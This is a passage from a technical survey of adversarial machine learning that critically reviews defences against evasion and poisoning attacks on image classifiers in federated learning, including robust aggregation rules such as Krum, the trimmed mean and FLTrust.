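The paper's claim of a 65.8% improvement over the best single defence is misleading. The figure is the average relative gain across six attacks on the industrial dataset, and most of it comes from one attack, DeepFool. The F1 score under DeepFool rose from 5.61% to 25.37%, which is a relative gain of 352% but still a poor result. Under another attack, AutoPGD, DYNAMITE did slightly worse than the single defence. The difference between their average F1 scores, about eight points, is a better measure of the improvement.

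The tests also used the same six attack methods as training, changing only the perturbation budget. They did not include attacks on the classifier that chooses the defence, which is itself a machine-learning model. An attacker might alter an input so that the classifier picks a defence that doesn't work against it.

### When noise helps the attacker

AMG's defender changes labels, but a service that returns confidence scores could instead add noise to the scores without changing the label. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (Bakos, Madani and Davoudi, 2024) tested this defence against an attacker trained with PPO on the GTSRB traffic signs. The attacker could change up to 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time. It lost 1 point for each change, earned 10 for fooling the classifier, and lost 10 if it had failed by the end of the attempt.

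They compared four kinds of output: the label alone, the label with its confidence, the true confidence for every class, and a noisy version of those confidences. The noisy version kept the top class's confidence but divided the rest at random among the other classes. If the classifier was 90% sure of "stop", the remaining 10% would be split differently each time, even for the same image.

The noise slowed the attacker at first but made little difference to its final success rate, which was about 73%, 74% and 83% against the three classifiers. For each classifier, the rates under the four kinds of output were within one or two percentage points of each other. The attacker could learn without the scores because its reward depended only on whether the label changed.

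The attacker did best with the noisy scores in four of the 43 sign classes for MobileNetV2, the smallest classifier, in two for ResNet18 and in one for DenseNet121. The largest effect was in one MobileNetV2 class, where success was 16 to 17 points higher than with either kind of accurate score and up to 30 points higher than with the label alone. Bakos and colleagues suggest that the noise acted as a kind of adversarial training for the attacker, especially on signs whose images were already noisy.

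They didn't test that explanation, and chance could account for some of these differences. They report results from a single random seed, and the success rates include the failed attempts made while the attacker was still learning. With DenseNet121, the attacker did best in ten classes when it saw only the label, although an attacker with more information could ignore the extra information. In many classes, differences between training runs may therefore matter as much as the noise.

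## Federated adversarial training

Federated adversarial training combines federated averaging with adversarial training by each client. The adversarial training can protect the model, but there is little sign that federation itself does. Federation also gives every participant a copy of the model that it can use to prepare attacks.

### What federation adds by itself

One argument for federation is that the clients' combined data is more varied than any one client's. Since extra data makes adversarial training more effective, hospitals with a few thousand scans each could gain from training together. But the gain would come from the extra scans, so an operator who could pool them in one place should do at least as well.

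Adversarially trained clients may also share their defences with other clients, because averaging the clients' models passes on some of what they have learned. *RobQFL* (El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 clients. When 20% to 50% of them used adversarial training, the shared model's accuracy under moderate attacks rose by about 15 points, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. The models were tiny simulated quantum circuits that sorted 8-by-8-pixel images into three classes, so ordinary networks may not benefit as much.

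A third argument is that federated learning has no central data store. This helps privacy and prevents an intruder from stealing or corrupting all the training data in one place. It does little against evasion, because the attacker needs to know about the model but usually doesn't need the training data.

Tests without any defence show no benefit from federation. El Maouaki and colleagues' federated model had a clean accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 80.6% for the same model trained centrally. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, accuracy fell to 24.7% for the federated model and 32.9% for the central one, and at 0.2 both were nearly zero. Larger, conventional networks did no better. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) attacked two kinds of federated network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Without adversarial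 training, accuracy under attack was below 1% in every case.

### Attacks by participating clients

In each round the server sends the current parameters to the clients, so any client can run a white-box attack on its own computer. The attack needs no queries to the deployed service, so a query detector such as Blacklight has nothing to detect until the adversarial example arrives. A client that has left the federation can do the same with the last parameters it received.

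*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) compares internal attacks with external ones, in which the attacker has to train a substitute model separately. Adversarial training did much worse against internal attacks and did not reduce their success enough on its own. RobustBench accuracies also assume a white-box attacker, so this doesn't make a federated model weaker than a central one with the same parameters. But if strangers can join the federation, the operator should judge the model by its white-box results.

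The same study also examines personalised federated learning, in which each client ends up with a somewhat different model. An attacker's copy then no longer matches the victim's exactly, and the attack has to transfer from one to the other. Xiong and colleagues analysed when it will. Let w_A and w_V be the attacker's and the victim's parameters. If ι is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the parameters change, then for any adversarial example x′

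|L(w_A; x′) − L(w_V; x′)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

Both clients start each round from the same shared parameters, so their models differ only because of their local training since then. With some further assumptions, Xiong and colleagues derive a limit on this difference that grows with the number of local steps and with the gap between the two clients' class shares:

D = sum over classes c of |p_A(c) − p_V(c)|

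If the attacker's images are half cats and half dogs, and the victim's are 80% cats and 20% dogs, D is 0.6. If the two sets of images share no classes, D is 2. In the experiments, a larger D tended to go with a larger difference in loss, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other.

The inequality limits how large the difference in loss can be, so clients with similar data are exposed to each other's attacks. Clients with different data may be exposed too, because the actual difference may be much smaller than the limit. Undefended accuracy stayed below 1% even when the clients' data differed, so the variation gave no useful protection.

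Xiong and colleagues trained with FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises each client for moving far from the shared parameters. The penalty makes training on varied data more stable, but it also keeps the clients' models close together, which should make attacks transfer more easily between them.

### One round of training

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues introduced federated adversarial training in 2020. It applies the min-max objective to each client's data and combines the results:

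min over θ of (n₁/n)·R₁(θ) + (n₂/n)·R₂(θ) + … + (n_K/n)·R_K(θ)

Here R_k(θ) is the average worst-case loss over client k's nₖ examples. With these weights, the sum equals Madry and colleagues' usual adversarial training objective for the pooled data. Federated training therefore has the same objective as central training, and at best it produces the same model without moving the data.

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, ran this procedure on CIFAR-10. One round goes as follows:

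1. The server sends the current parameters to every client.
2. Each client takes a batch of its own images and runs seven steps of PGD on each one, using its local copy of the model.
3. The client updates its copy on the altered images, along with others that carry random noise. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has gone through its data between one and five times.
4. The client sends its new parameters to the server, which combines them by federated averaging.

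Dang and colleagues repeated this for 50 to 200 rounds. Every client has to run the inner attack itself, which can be a heavy load for a phone.

### Why robust updates conflict

If each client took a single gradient step per round, using all of its data, averaging the results would give the same parameters as one step on the pooled data. But every round requires sending the whole model in both directions, so clients usually take many steps before sending back their parameters. This causes little trouble if the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), because every client is solving nearly the same problem. With non-IID data, for example when one client has mostly images of cats and another mostly images of trucks, each client moves towards a different solution.

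Suppose the model has a single parameter θ, and two clients of equal size have these robust losses:

R₁ = 4.5θ² and R₂ = 0.5(θ − 10)²

The average loss is lowest at θ = 1, and the shared model settles there if the clients take one small step per round. If each client instead fully minimizes its own loss in each round, the clients return 0 and 10. The server averages these to 5, where the average loss is 62.5, compared with 22.5 at θ = 1, and further rounds leave the model at 5.

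Adversarial training can add to the conflict between clients' updates because each client generates attacks on its own copy of the model. If a client's data contains only cats and dogs, its model soon learns to give "truck" a very low score, so the attacks make the model mistake cats for dogs and hardly ever for trucks. The client's updates then strengthen the boundary between cats and dogs but do little for the boundary between cats and trucks, which another client's updates may be moving.

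CalFAT, which Chen, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, corrects for skewed labels. Dang and colleagues describe it as adjusting a client's class scores during training according to how common each class is in that client's data. Such corrections usually add the logarithm of each class's share of the client's data to its score before computing the loss.

For a client with 90% cats and 10% dogs, this correction raises the score for "cat" relative to "dog" by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. To reach a 90% probability for an image of a dog, the network must then score "dog" about 4.4 above "cat" before the correction is added, compared with 2.2 if no correction were used. The rare dogs therefore have more influence on the parameters. The network is also pushed less towards a general preference for cats, since the correction already accounts for how common they are. The client omits the correction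 when using the model.

If a client has no truck images, the correction mostly stops the client from lowering the score for "truck". The client still can't learn what an altered truck looks like, so it depends on other clients for that.

### Robust accuracy under transferred attacks

Xiong and colleagues' defence combines federated adversarial training with a module that filters each image. The module uses singular value decomposition, which represents an image as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. During training, the client learns which strengths to reduce to suppress the patterns that attacks exploit. The training loss weights clean and adversarial images equally.

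The tests used 10 or 100 clients over 400 rounds. The attacker was a client that ran 100 attack steps on its local model, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and sent the perturbed inputs to another client. The table shows accuracy for a WideResNet under the most successful of four such attacks.

| Data | Federated, no defence | Federated adversarial training | Xiong and colleagues' defence | Central training |
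|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | Below 1% | 78.22% | 82.50% | 80.78% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | Below 1% | 45.68% | 54.11% | Not reported |
| SVHN, IID | Below 1% | 54.90% | 56.48% | 87.57% |
| SVHN, non-IID | Below 1% | 23.22% | 24.99% | Not reported |

Most of the improvement over no defence comes from adversarial training. The filter adds about eight points on non-IID CIFAR-10, but less than two on SVHN.

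The full defence falls about 27 points short of the central results for the same images on non-IID CIFAR-10, and 63 points short on non-IID SVHN. On SVHN it is 31 points short even with IID data. Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of this shortfall, because the defended network still labelled 92% of clean images correctly on non-IID SVHN.

These gaps are rough estimates. Xiong and colleagues call the central results an upper bound, but their defence beat one of them on IID CIFAR-10, and they don't explain how they trained the central networks. With a smaller network on the same data, the defence was 14 points below the central result. The drop from IID to non-IID data could also come from either the data or the amount of training, because clients went through their data once per round in the IID tests and three times in the non-IID tests. El Maouaki and colleagues' experiments also suggest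 that non-IID data reduces robustness, though: it halved when almost all of each client's images came from one class.

These accuracies cannot be compared with the white-box results on RobustBench, because the attacker used its own local model. In plain federated averaging, it could attack the final shared model directly. Xiong and colleagues also did not test an attacker who takes the filter into account. Such an attacker could include the filter when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did with earlier input transformations.

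### Sharing a small balanced dataset

Dang and colleagues reduced the conflict between clients by giving them some data in common. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each class, a fifth of the training set, and gave every client a share of this pool to add to its own images. In one experiment, each of five clients had images from only two classes before receiving its share. The table shows the results for different shares of the pool.

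| Share of the pool | Images received per client | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 75.29% | 51.51% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 73.31% | 56.64% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 73.77% | 56.16% |

The first 1,000 images doubled robust accuracy, and the next 3,000 added less than four points. Beyond 4,000 images, the results went up and down without a clear trend.

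The clients lose some privacy, because they have to share some of the data that federated learning was supposed to keep local. Dang and colleagues did not measure how much this exposes. It hardly matters for photographs of ships and frogs, but a hospital might have to show patients' scans to every other participant. Because the gain is steep at first, a federation that can share any data would get most of the benefit from a small pool. Public or synthetic images might also work if they were similar enough to the private ones.

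In a separate test with very uneven class proportions, Dang and colleagues' data-sharing method did better than CalFAT, which shares no data. CalFAT had a clean accuracy of 64.69% and an accuracy of 35.02% under the one-step attack. The data-sharing method had a clean accuracy of 68.52%, but the paper gives two figures for its accuracy under attack, 50.17% in the text and 54.66% in a table. The lower figure is probably right, because it matches the claimed relative improvement of 43.3% over CalFAT.

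The robust accuracies are probably too high because the one-step attack is weak and Dang and colleagues add random noise to the test images to disrupt the attacker's changes. An adaptive attacker would average over that noise. Some results also make little sense as measurements of robustness. With ten clients and IID data, accuracy was 66.23% on clean images but 77% under PGD. A proper attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The comparison between no sharing and some sharing is more convincing because the difference is so large.

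### Lorica and personalised models

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lets each client keep a model suited to its own data instead of making the clients' data more alike. The method starts with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and freezes its original parameters. The clients then train a small add-on to its layers, using LoRA-FA, and send only the add-on to the server for averaging. For the medium-sized transformer, this is about 1 million parameters instead of 85 million. Each client also trains its own final classifier, which never leaves the device.

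The idea is that clients can jointly learn to resist adversarial changes, while each client's final decision should reflect the classes in its own data. In a second phase, each client trains a few layers on clean images to recover some clean accuracy, choosing the layers where this should harm robustness least.

The table shows average results for 15 clients on CIFAR-10. Gen-AF is a method for making pre-trained models robust, and Sylva is an earlier version of Lorica.

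| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging with PGD training | 39.25% | 42.50% |
| FedProx with Gen-AF | 54.70% | 46.21% |
| Sylva | 59.03% | 55.03% |
| Lorica | 60.83% | 57.52% |

Qi and colleagues report that Lorica improves clean accuracy by up to 55.0% and robustness by up to 35.3%. These are relative gains over the first row, equal to 21.6 and 15.0 percentage points. Lorica gains 6.1 and 11.3 points compared with FedProx and Gen-AF, but only 1.8 and 2.5 compared with Sylva.

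The PGD test was probably too weak. In the first row, accuracy under attack is again higher than clean accuracy. Lorica also did worse under the one-step fast gradient sign method, at 54.26%, than under PGD, although PGD takes more steps and should do at least as much damage. The safest upper limit on Lorica's robustness in these tests is its lowest accuracy, 53.18%, which it had under an attack prepared on the public transformer without access to the client's parameters.

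The clients in this comparison also had fairly similar data. Qi and colleagues divided the images using a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the shares are. With their setting of 10, a class that makes up 10% of the data on average typically varies by about three percentage points from client to client. At 0.1, the most uneven setting that Xiong and colleagues used, it varies by about 21 percentage points, and one or two classes can dominate a client's data. When Qi and colleagues tested more uneven data, every method performed worse, but Lorica still performed best.

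One part of Lorica probably contributes very little. To help with rare classes, it gives a class with n images the weight

(1 − γ) / (1 − γⁿ)

With the default γ of 0.9, a class with 10 images gets a weight of 0.154, one with 50 gets 0.1005, and one with 300 gets 0.1000. An average client in the CIFAR-10 test has more than 300 images per class, so nearly all classes get the same weight.

Personal classifiers also mean that no other client has an exact copy of the victim's model. But the layers below the classifier are largely the same for everyone, so a malicious client could still craft an input whose activations there match those of another class, as Tramèr and colleagues did against detectors. The victim's classifier would then probably misclassify the input.

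### A federated detector with no attacker

Non-IID data can seriously damage a model even when nobody attacks it. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) studied a system that looks for unusual behaviour in connected industrial and medical devices. They built a dataset of 71,980 device-behaviour records and trained the detector both centrally and with federated averaging.

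Robalino-Díaz and colleagues report that the detector's recall, the share of anomalies it catches, fell from 0.993 with central training to 0.530 with federated training. Recall was lowest for medical devices, at 0.290. Federation lowered recall even though no attacker was altering inputs to evade the detector or sending false updates to the server.

The federated detector's AUC was still 0.995 despite its low recall. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas recall depends on a threshold. For example, if the detector flags scores above 0.5, but every anomaly scores 0.4 and every normal record 0.1, the AUC is 1 and recall is zero. The detector's scores had become less reliable as probabilities. A separate threshold for each type of device might recover much of the lost recall, but the operator would need labelled examples from each type to set it.

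## Robust aggregation against malicious clients

Robust aggregation replaces federated averaging with a rule that limits the damage from false updates sent by malicious clients. It addresses poisoning but not evasion. Even if the server excludes every false update, the finished model still misclassifies adversarial examples unless the clients also trained on them.

An attacker can poison the updates in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples on a client's device, for instance by swapping their labels, and the device computes its update from them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes control of the software and can send any numbers. Model poisoning is more powerful, but the attacker has to break into the device first.

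A single client can control a plain average. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and the nine honest clients' values for one parameter add up to 9. An attacker who wants the average to be −5 sends −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Researchers call clients that may send anything Byzantine, and most Byzantine-robust rules rely on the honest clients roughly agreeing with each other. Suppose there are K clients, of which at most c are malicious. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately:

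- The coordinate-wise median sorts the K values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if K is even.
- The trimmed mean sorts the values, removes the β largest and the β smallest, and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates instead. For each update, the server finds the K − c − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It then adopts only the update with the smallest total.

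The median tolerates any number of malicious clients below half of the K clients. The trimmed mean tolerates up to β malicious clients, where β must be below K/2. Krum's guarantee requires c < (K − 2)/2. With 100 clients, the limits are 49 for the median, 49 for the trimmed mean with the largest possible β, and 48 for Krum. The operator must choose β or c in advance, without knowing how many clients are malicious.

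The table shows how each rule aggregates five values for one parameter, the last of which is malicious. In both cases, the four honest values have a mean and median of 1.0.

| Rule | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 1.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | 0.84 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Krum, c = 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In the first case the honest clients agree closely, so the robust rules almost eliminate the effect of the −20. In the second case the robust rules do worse than the plain mean. The malicious value is the same as an honest one, so nothing in the five numbers could identify it. Krum does worst because the attacker's copy of 0.2 gives that value the lowest total squared distance to its two nearest neighbours. Those neighbours are at distances of 0 and 0.4, so the total is 0.16, compared with 0.32 for the next best value, 0.6.

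The robust rules still limit the attacker in the second case. Sending −20 instead of 0.2 would drag the mean down to −3.2 but leave the median at 0.6. How far the attacker can move the median depends on how far apart the honest values are, so a modest attack can shift it more when client data varies.

Yin and colleagues measured the unavoidable cost of malicious clients. If each client has n examples and a share α of the clients is malicious, then for a certain class of problems no method can have an error that shrinks faster than

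α/√n + 1/√(nK)

apart from constants and logarithms. The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the first is the attackers' contribution. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 20% of clients malicious, the terms are 0.02 and 0.01. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median if each client has enough data.

These guarantees are much weaker for neural networks trained on real clients' data. They assume that all honest clients draw from the same distribution and that the loss is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. The formula also leaves out the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of the median and trimmed mean is √d times the best possible, or 1,000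 times for a model with a million parameters. An attacker can shift every parameter a little without standing out in any of them, just as an evasion attack spreads a small change over every pixel.

### Attacks that hide among honest updates

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks to exploit this weakness. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then pushes it the other way as far as the aggregation rule allows. Formally, the attacker maximises

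s₁(w₁ − w′₁) + s₂(w₂ − w′₂) + … + s_d(w_d − w′_d)

where w and w′ are the aggregated parameters without and with the attack, and each sⱼ is +1 if the parameter would have risen and −1 if it would have fallen.

The best attack on the trimmed mean is for every malicious client to send a value just below the lowest honest one whenever a parameter would otherwise have risen. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and β is 20. The server removes the 20 lowest values, which are all malicious, and the 20 highest, which are all honest. It then averages the 60 lowest honest values. This average includes no malicious values but is still too low, by about 0.42 standard deviations if the honest values follow a bell curve. The attacker can repeat this for every parameter in every round.

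An attacker who can't see the honest updates can estimate them by having the malicious clients train normally and calculating the mean and standard deviation of their results. To push a parameter down, the malicious clients then send values three to four standard deviations below that mean. In one test with 100 clients, this method estimated the direction correctly for 76% of parameters.

In the attack on Krum, one malicious client moves the previous global model in the harmful direction and sends the result, and the other malicious clients send nearly identical copies. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each model by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. The copies account for 19 of those, so the harmful model only has to be close to 59 honest ones. The attacker starts with a large move and halves it until Krum would select the harmful model.

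Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and moderately non-IID data. The table gives the error rates of neural networks on Fashion-MNIST (ten classes of small clothing images) and CH-MNIST (eight classes of tissue images from cancer patients). A "partial" attacker knows only the malicious clients' data and models, while a "full" attacker knows every client's.

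| Data | Rule | No attack | Swapped labels | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 16% | 16% | 90% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 10% | 12% | 26% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median | 9% | 12% | 21% | 29% |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST | Median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

The attack raised Krum's error rate on Fashion-MNIST to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Swapping labels had no effect on Krum there, so tests using only that attack would have missed the weakness. The partial attacks were nearly as harmful as the full ones, so keeping the honest clients' data secret gives little protection.

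Making the clients' data more varied raised the error rates under the median and trimmed mean, as the worked example suggests, while Krum's error rates fluctuated. Keeping the aggregation rule secret helped in some cases. An attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, but it raised the median's error from 13% to 20%.

The training error kept falling during these attacks, so operators would see no sudden rise that might prompt them to return to an earlier model. Even when Fang and colleagues kept the global model with the lowest test error, on MNIST the partial attack raised Krum's error from 10% to 69% and the median's from 6% to 11%.

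### How many clients an attacker can control

Fang and colleagues found that their attacks became effective once more than about 10% to 15% of clients were malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that attackers rarely control close to that share in practice. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones.

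Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federation. Cross-device federations have thousands to billions of phones or similar devices and use only a few of them in each round. Cross-silo federations have up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, which all take part in every round. The table compares what earlier research assumed with what they consider realistic for cross-device systems.

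| | Earlier research | Realistic cross-device system |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients used per round | All | A small fraction |
| Malicious share, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% |
| Malicious share, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |

The limits on the share of clients that are malicious come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of malicious clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues justify the limits by the cost of an attack. A model-poisoning attacker has to buy phones at about $25 each, rent an undetected network of hacked devices, or build a new one, and then keep the malicious software compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

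This argument is much stronger for large federations than for small ones. In a federation of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million. In a federation of 10,000, it is a single phone. The argument also assumes the operator can keep out fake clients, whereas Fang and colleagues assume an attacker can add large numbers of them. An operator who doesn't check that each client is a genuine device should therefore not rely on the 0.01% limit.

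Shejwalkar and colleagues first tested plain averaging, with no defence. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and Purchase contains shopping records in 100. The table shows the accuracies reported in the paper's introduction.

| Data | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
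| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of about five points from data poisoning and only two from model poisoning. The CIFAR-10 test of model poisoning is also hard to interpret, because the stated share of malicious clients is 0.01%, but even one client among 1,000 would be 0.1%.

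Plain averaging withstands attacks mainly because malicious clients are rarely selected for a round. The FEMNIST test used 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, only two or three of those selections would be malicious clients. But a selected attacker can multiply its harmful update by a huge number and ruin the model at once.

The reported accuracies do not show this, because Shejwalkar and colleagues use the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. A model that reaches 80% and is then destroyed still scores 80%. Their conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust therefore holds only if the operator notices the collapse and goes back to an earlier model. Even then, a loss of nine or ten points on two of the three datasets is substantial.

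Their evidence for simple defences is better. Norm-bounding limits the Euclidean length of each update to a threshold τ. The server multiplies any longer update ∇ by τ/‖∇‖ before averaging, so with a threshold of 5, an update of length 50 shrinks to a tenth of its size. When the server used norm-bounding, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum (which averages several updates that Krum selects), attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

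These tests used attacks designed for each rule. The strongest attack trained the model to increase its loss, then searched for the scale at which the harmful update would do the most damage after aggregation. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1% of clients were malicious, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than five points.

Norm-bounding takes about as much computation as plain averaging, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with no attack, norm-bounding matched plain averaging's 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, which works badly when each client has only a few classes. A large cross-device federation should therefore use at least norm-bounding, and has little reason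 to use Krum.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting how much data each client may contribute is an effective defence against data poisoning. Without a limit, an attacker can train on a very large set of mislabelled examples, which produces a larger and more harmful update.

In their tests of cross-silo federations, data poisoning had no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning because they consider it impractical. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's or hospital's systems for a long time, or a participant would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. This may be true of most such federations, but if one of ten hospitals becomes malicious, the attacker controls 10% of the clients and takes part in every round.

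These results all concern attacks that lower overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor attacker needs to change the output on only a few inputs. The reassuring figures from Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore don't apply to backdoors. The researchers note that data poisoning with swapped labels has planted backdoors despite leading defences, even though similar poisoning hardly affects overall accuracy.

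### Using trusted data on the server

The median, trimmed mean and Krum use no independent evidence about which updates are honest, so they fail when malicious clients outnumber honest ones. An operator with a small set of clean examples can use them to check the updates. Fang and colleagues tried this with 100 examples, removing the 20 models that most increased the loss on them. The trimmed mean's error under attack fell from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack, but Krum's fell only from 72% to 58%.

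Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the trusted data a larger role. In each round of FLTrust, the server trains on its own clean examples, called the root dataset, and obtains an update g₀. It then combines the clients' updates as follows:

1. Compute the cosine of the angle between each client's update gₖ and g₀. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
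2. Use the cosine as the client's trust score, TSₖ, but replace negative values with zero.
3. Rescale every client's update to the same length as g₀.
4. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Written as one formula, the combined update is

g = (1 / sum of TSₖ) · sum of TSₖ · (‖g₀‖/‖gₖ‖) · gₖ

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (3, 4). Two honest clients send (6, 8) and (4, 3), which have trust scores of 1 and 0.96. A malicious client sends (−30, −40), which points the opposite way and has a trust score of 0. The combined update is about (3.49, 3.51). If the malicious client sends (5, 0) instead, its trust score is 0.6 and the combined update is about (3.84, 2.69). The attacker can change the direction of the combined update but can't reverse it, because every update with a trust score above 0 is within 90 degrees of the server's.

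Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets against existing attacks and an adaptive attack designed for it. The adaptive attacker knew every client's update and the server's, and adjusted the malicious updates to move the model in the wrong direction. On MNIST with IID data and 60% of clients malicious, the error rate was 4%, the same as for federated averaging with no attack. The root dataset had fewer than 100 examples. The three earlier rules can't be expected to work when most clients are malicious, so this result is an advance if it holds.

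The adaptive attack may have been too weak to establish that. Cao and colleagues considered its exact gradient impractical to compute, so they estimated it by moving a malicious update in one random direction at a time, which is very imprecise for a model with many parameters. But the attacker's objective is a single number obtained from the updates by simple arithmetic, so standard software should be able to compute the exact gradient with little computation. Exact gradients sharply lowered the measured robustness of DiffPure, and FLTrust should be tested with them too.

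FLTrust also has a proven bound on how far the trained model can be from the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof requires a strongly convex loss and a root dataset from the same distribution as the clients' data. One factor in the bound is roughly σ√(3.6d/|D₀|), where σ describes how much the gradient varies between examples, d is the number of model parameters, and |D₀| is the number of root examples. With a million parameters and 100 root examples, this factor is about 190σ, so the theorem gives little assurance about a neural network.

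Loss-based client clustering uses the trusted data more directly. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server computes the loss of each client's model on the trusted examples. It then uses a standard clustering method to divide the losses into a low and a high group, and averages only the models in the low group. The operator doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

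Their theoretical argument covers a simpler version that keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. Suppose this loss is always within δ of the true loss. The chosen model's loss on the trusted data can't exceed the honest models' average, since otherwise the server would have chosen one of them. Its true loss is therefore at most 2δ above the honest models' average true loss. The argument works even if only one client is honest, but it doesn't cover the version with clustering that they tested.

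The tests used ten clients with IID data. Five became malicious in round 15 of 50 and then swapped their labels, reversed the sign of their updates or added random noise. The table shows average accuracy after the attacks began.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, swapped labels | CIFAR-10, reversed signs | MNIST, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based clustering | 67.03% | 64.90% | 65.48% | 98.41% |
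| Mean | 67.31% | 31.78% | 1.94% | 36.71% |
| Median | 66.37% | 33.22% | 2.34% | 41.25% |
| Krum | 60.31% | 60.18% | 59.19% | 48.69% |
| Multi-Krum | 66.64% | 65.06% | 65.46% | 49.82% |

The clustering method was the only one that worked in every test, but it did no better than Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10. Its clear advantage was on tests with swapped labels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The comparison favours it, because the median and Krum are not guaranteed to work when half of the clients are malicious. The server also had plenty of trusted data. For CIFAR-10 it had about 5,000 images, as many as each client had and at least 50 times as many as FLTrust used.

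More seriously, the malicious clients in these tests acted independently and did not try to evade the clustering. Suppose five honest models have losses near 0.45 and four malicious ones have losses of 2.3. If a fifth malicious client sends a model with a loss of 50, the clustering puts that model in the high group and the other nine in the low group, so the server averages four malicious models with the honest ones. Capping the losses might prevent this attack, but Kritharakis and colleagues do not report testing such an attack.

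Attackers who act independently can also be more sophisticated than those in these tests. *XFED* (2026) presents a model-poisoning attack on Byzantine-robust classifiers in which the malicious clients do not collude. Such an attack doesn't need the near-identical updates that Fang and colleagues used against Krum, so checking for suspiciously similar clients would probably be less effective against it.

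A backdoor could also pass the loss check, because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean examples. FLTrust instead compares the direction of updates, and Cao and colleagues report that it withstood a backdoor attack in which malicious clients enlarged their updates.

Both methods can also exclude honest clients whose data differs from the server's trusted data. If a hospital treats mostly rare conditions and the trusted data contains few of them, the hospital's model may have a high loss on that data and its update may point in an unusual direction. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works as long as the trusted data isn't too different from the clients' combined data. Kritharakis and colleagues tested only IID data and left non-IID data to future work.

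## Reinforcement learning that weighs clients' updates

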